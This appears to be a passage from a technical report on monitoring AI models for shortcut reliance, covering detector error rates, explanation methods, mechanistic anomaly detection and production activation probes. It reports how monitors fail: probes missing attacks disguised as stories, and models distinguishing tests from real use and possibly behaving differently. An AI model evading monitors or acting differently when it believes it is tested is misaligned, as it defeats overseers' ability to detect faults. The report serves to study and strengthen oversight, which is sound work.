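The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how common shortcuts are among models like the one under test. Suppose 10% of such models rely on a shortcut, and the detector has 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Out of 1,000 models | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with a shortcut | 90 | 10 |
| 900 without one | 45 | 855 |
| Share with a shortcut | 67% | 1.2% |

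One alarm in three is false, even though the detector correctly clears 95% of sound models. When the detector raises no alarm, the chance that a model uses a shortcut falls from 10% to about 1.2%.

These results depend on uncertain inputs. If the detector's power is 68%, the lower end of the interval above, there is a 3.6% chance that the model uses a shortcut when the detector raises no alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 14% and the power is 90%, there is only a 42% chance that the model uses a shortcut when the detector raises an alarm.

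The 10% starting probability should be adjusted to reflect what the checker already knows. If the list of suspected shortcuts and the comparison of sites put the chance of a shortcut at 50%, an alarm raises that chance to 95%, while no alarm still leaves it at 9.5%.

### Detectors with the same blind spot

When two detectors each have 90% power, the chance that both miss a shortcut is 1% only if their misses are independent.

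Suppose 8 of every 100 shortcuts are of a kind that neither detector can catch, such as a slight blur, and each detector independently misses 2 of the other 92. Each still has 90% power, but adding the second detector reduces the misses only from 10 in 100 to just over 8. If all their misses were independent, it would reduce them to 1. If the detectors' false alarms are independent, the chance of a shortcut when neither raises an alarm is about 1%, compared with 0.12% if their misses were independent too.

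The checker should run both detectors on the same planted copies and compare the misses to see whether the detectors share a weakness. If each misses 2 of 20 copies, they would miss the same two by chance only once in 190 tests. Missing the same two is therefore good evidence of a shared weakness, and adding a third detector of the same type probably won't help.

### Tests of explanation methods

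Explanation methods were an early candidate for finding shortcuts, and researchers had published striking examples of their success. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested these methods on planted cues. They trained image networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class.

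They measured reliance by adding the cue to images that the network had put in other classes. A network counted as relying on the cue if this moved more than 85% of the images into the cue's class, and as clean if it moved fewer than 10%.

Four of the methods map the parts of an image that influenced the output. The table shows how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. All the images contained the tag.

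| Method | Bone age, shortcut model | Bone age, clean model | Dogs, shortcut model | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but for dogs they highlighted it almost as strongly when the model didn't. With the gradient method, the clean model's map matched the tag more closely than the shortcut model's did. Every method would have seemed successful if tested only on the shortcut model, so a validation test also needs clean copies.

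All four methods had trouble detecting the blur. TCAV, which scores concepts chosen by the user, gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and stripes, but only when the researchers tested for those cues by name.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some of the participants about possible shortcuts.

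| Explanation shown | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The figures are medians. Without a warning, explanations made participants less confident in the faulty model but didn't lead them to reject it. Only participants with both a warning and TCAV rejected it. The figures are rough, since participants with a warning but no explanation preferred the faulty model to the clean one.

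The test was especially demanding because, to simulate an unknown shortcut, the researchers compared explanations only on images without the cue. A hospital's records would normally contain some images with the tag, so a checker who looked at enough maps might notice it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to score explanation methods and concluded that some may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Four years later, the audio study had better results with a method that groups recurring patterns across many explanations. The 2022 results don't rule out newer methods, but any explanation method needs the same test on clean and planted copies before a hospital relies on it.

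### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2022, is a way to check whether a model produced an answer for the usual reason. A detector trained on the model's internal activity in trusted cases flags new cases where that activity looks different, so nobody has to specify the wrong reason in advance.

The research group EleutherAI tested this with "quirky" language models. It fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to use an unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. The rule sometimes gave the right answer, so a model could answer a Bob prompt correctly for the wrong reason.

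The detector in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) learned only from Alice's easy questions. It combined the outputs of probes at every layer into a list x and calculated the distance from the trusted cases as

d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ).

Here μ is the average list for trusted cases, and Σ records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. A difference therefore counts for more in an entry that is normally stable. The researchers then measured how well the distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's, and the average AUROC was 0.95.

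But a detector could have done this by noticing the name Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 names for each role, with different names for training and testing the detector. This usually made detection harder. The next table gives the average AUROC across many detectors, with the best result in brackets, for four tasks where both models had learned the quirk.

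| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Positive or negative text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

Detection worked well for arithmetic but not reliably elsewhere. The same detectors that recognised Bob's population answers in Mistral did no better than chance on average in Llama, so success on one model doesn't validate a detector for another.

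Outcome checks can't separate Alice from Bob on questions where their answers are the same, so results on these questions are especially relevant to right answers with wrong reasons. The best method for Mistral, which could also use unlabelled test cases, had an AUROC of 0.93 on them. The same method averaged 0.81 in Llama.

A change in the mix of cases can make a detector fail, as happened with a science quiz. Over 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". The best AUROC for Mistral was only 0.64. A hospital's detector could fail in a similar way if it was trained on mostly healthy patients and then used on mostly sick ones.

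The detectors also shared blind spots. Across tasks and layers, the distance method's AUROC correlated at 0.97 with that of another method using activations, and at 0.99 with that of one using sparse autoencoder features. The correlation was only 0.60 with a method based on the estimated effects of changing parts of the network. This last method was worse on average, but it sometimes did slightly better than chance where activation methods failed. Simply combining the two types didn't improve results.

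Johnston and colleagues conclude that these detectors may suit low-stakes uses but need improvement for high-stakes ones. Like counterfactual simulation, they can't detect a wrong mechanism that runs normally, so they would miss a model that relies on S for every patient. They can detect a switch from C to S only if the model used C in the trusted cases.

### Probes in production

AI developers now run probes on live traffic, mainly to detect misuse. The most detailed report so far, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind has used the findings to deploy probes in its Gemini models. These probes don't look for shortcuts, but any monitor that reads activations faces similar problems.

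The main difficulty was long inputs. The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts that could approach a million tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
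| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores across a whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. Averaging over small windows was a compromise that worked without training on long prompts. Including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. A hospital that tests a probe on short notes and then uses it on full patient histories could have the same problem.

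The chosen probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe's result only when its score is below a lower threshold or above an upper one, and passing all other cases to a larger model. Passing on about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than the probe or the larger model alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production system that also uses a linear probe as its first stage, and reports the system's refusal rate from the first week of live traffic.

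### Setting thresholds

The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They used separate data for choosing the threshold and for the final test.

Suppose a hospital monitor handles 10,000 requests a day, and a shortcut affects 100 of them.

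| Threshold | Affected requests caught | Unaffected requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 90% power, 5% false alarms | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| High: 60% power, 1% false alarms | 60 | 99 | 38% |

If a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss, the weighted error is 5.5% for the low threshold and 4.5% for the high one, so the hospital should choose the high threshold. With equal weights, the figures are 7.5% and 20.5%, so the low threshold is better. The hospital also has to consider how many flags its staff can review.

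### When probes stop working

A probe that worked before release can fail after the model changes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small language models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models and tested the probes without retraining them.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC fell below 0.70 |
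|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (storing the numbers with less precision) | 1.9% of tests | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with small added components | 43% | 14% |
| The same kind of fine-tuning on a quantised model | 54% | 14% |

The privacy probes were the most fragile, with large performance drops in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. These percentages are less precise than 2,520 tests would normally give, because many tests differed only in the layer or the random sample used to train the probe. Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but in a different direction. In a separate test, realigning the new activations without labels repaired all 111 cases.

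*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning harmed probes much more than quantisation did. Duan had found refusal probes fairly stable, but in this study, probes for a task from the same refusal dataset lost about 8 to 10 AUROC points on one model after refusal training. A checker should therefore retest every probe after fine-tuning, including those that earlier studies found stable.

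Changes in the input can affect a probe even when the model stays the same. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that an ordinary typo strongly changes the activations at the affected token, and that the effect fades over later tokens. A probe that reads a single token is therefore vulnerable if the typo falls on that token. Routine differences in how the model is run seem to matter less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that changing the number of requests processed together or the numerical precision did not harm probes reading a fixed prompt.

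### A monitoring plan

Cheap checks can run on every request, while slower ones need samples or a specific reason to run.

| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| Every request | Record the time, site, device and model version. Stop if an image or required entry is missing. Run a probe or anomaly detector if it has passed validation. |
| A random sample each week | Repeat the paired-input tests for the listed cues. Have an expert review some flagged and some unflagged cases. |
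| When outcomes become available | Compare calibration and AUROC by site and period, allowing for treatment that followed the prediction. |
| Every change to the model | Replay a fixed set of cases, repeat the input tests, retest the probes and reset their thresholds. |
| Every change to data or practice, such as a new scanner or triage rule | Compare each affected cue's link to the outcome before and after, and test whether the model relies on it. |

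Reviewing unflagged cases is the only way to estimate how many faults the monitor misses. If an expert finds no faults in 300 randomly chosen unflagged cases, up to about 1% of all unflagged cases could still be faulty. With almost 10,000 unflagged requests a day, that could mean nearly 100 missed faults daily.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that tests 20 cues every week at the 5% level will get one false alarm a week on average if the model uses none of them. At the 1% level, it will get one about every five weeks. The hospital can use the 5% level to choose cues for a second test and the 1% level to decide whether to restrict the system.

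Some decisions also need randomisation if treatment hides the outcomes, as in the infection example.

### After an alarm

1. **Confirm it by another method.** In the earlier example, an alarm meant a 67% chance of a shortcut. If an independent test with the same error rates also finds one, the chance rises to 97%. If that test finds nothing, the chance falls to 17%. A paired-input test is a good way to confirm an alarm from a probe. If nobody can edit the cue, the screen from Ravuru and Srivastava can use existing cases instead.
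2. **Restrict use while the work continues.** If the cue is unreliable at one hospital, that hospital can stop using the system or return to an earlier procedure. Other hospitals may be able to continue if their records show that the cue's link still holds. If an error could cause serious harm, the restriction should come before confirmation.
3. **Retrain or repair the model.** Developers can remove the cue or add cases where it disagrees with the outcome.
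4. **Retest with fresh cues.** The model may have switched to a substitute, such as the style of the notes after developers removed the hospital code. The checker should therefore test the original cue, likely substitutes and cues that the developers haven't seen.

Fresh tests are also necessary because developers may accidentally select a model that evades the detector. Suppose they train ten new versions that all still use the shortcut, and the detector has a 10% chance of missing it in each. If the misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one version passes, and it would be a mistake to release that version because it passed. The checker should withhold some planted cues and one detection method from the developers until the final test.

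### Should internal evidence decide deployment?

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation of a model's internals shouldn't be the deciding condition for its use. It compares AI systems to surgeons, whom hospitals authorise through exams, supervision, monitoring and liability without understanding how their brains work. The paper would authorise an AI system only for a particular use, and only if someone independent can check its outputs, someone monitors it and takes responsibility for it, people affected can appeal, and there is a procedure for withdrawing it. Under this proposal, strength on one condition can't make up for the absence of another.

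They cite a clinical study that found a 53-point gap between how well a model's internal states and its outputs revealed hazards, and conclude that understanding a model doesn't give people control over it. The study is good evidence of this, but it also shows why internal evidence can be useful, because the outputs alone would not have revealed what information the model contained.

The comparison with surgeons is weaker for hidden miscalibration, because monitoring outcomes can identify a surgeon whose patients do badly but not a shortcut that still works. Konrad and colleagues don't rely on outcomes alone, though. They accept that internal evidence can distinguish real competence from a spurious correlation, but they object to requiring it universally.

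Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that decision-makers probably won't accept the cost of withdrawing an AI system if a probe suggests it has a harmful aim its developers didn't intend, but nobody can point to harmful behaviour that people understand. Internal methods could still help by finding an input that produces the behaviour, or by supporting one explanation of behaviour people have already seen. Redwood Research adds that someone who searches hard enough may be able to make any model look bad, so a checker should report how many inputs the search covered.

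The pneumonia case partly supports this argument. The team rejected its neural net before it could harm anyone, so people don't always need to see a failure before they act. But the team acted on a readable rule whose danger any doctor could see. An unexplained probe score would probably have been less convincing.

The case for internal evidence is strongest when behaviour can't separate the hypotheses. Behaviour can separate them in the wristband example, because editing the record shows whether the model reads the wristband or the symptom. They are harder to separate when a model behaves badly only in response to an unknown trigger, or when it recognises tests and behaves differently during them. Konrad and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished records of tests from records of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. They also accept that internal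 inspection may be the most direct way to detect deceptive aims.

If a sound model and a faulty one would behave identically in every available test, a 10% chance of a fault remains 10% however many of those tests the model passes. An internal detector with 90% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would raise that chance to 67% if it flagged the model and lower it to 1.2% if it didn't. But those error rates are measured on planted faults, and nobody can be sure that they apply to an unknown natural one.

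Current results favour trying behavioural methods first. In *AuditBench*, internal tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent prompts and read answers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more favourable to internal methods in general, but it describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge for them. An internal alarm can therefore justify delaying a release and looking for a behavioural test, but the absence of an alarm shouldn't be enough to approve the release. If no behavioural test can distinguish between the hypotheses and a fault could cause serious harm, an unresolved internal alarm is a good reason to keep the system out of use.

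### What monitoring rules require

Konrad and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires post-market monitoring from providers of high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in employment, credit, education and critical infrastructure. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

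For medical devices in the United States, Konrad and colleagues rate authorisation and review as strong but monitoring after release as weak. They cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration, which found that only 62 (9.0%) had documents that included a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Manufacturers may still monitor the other devices.
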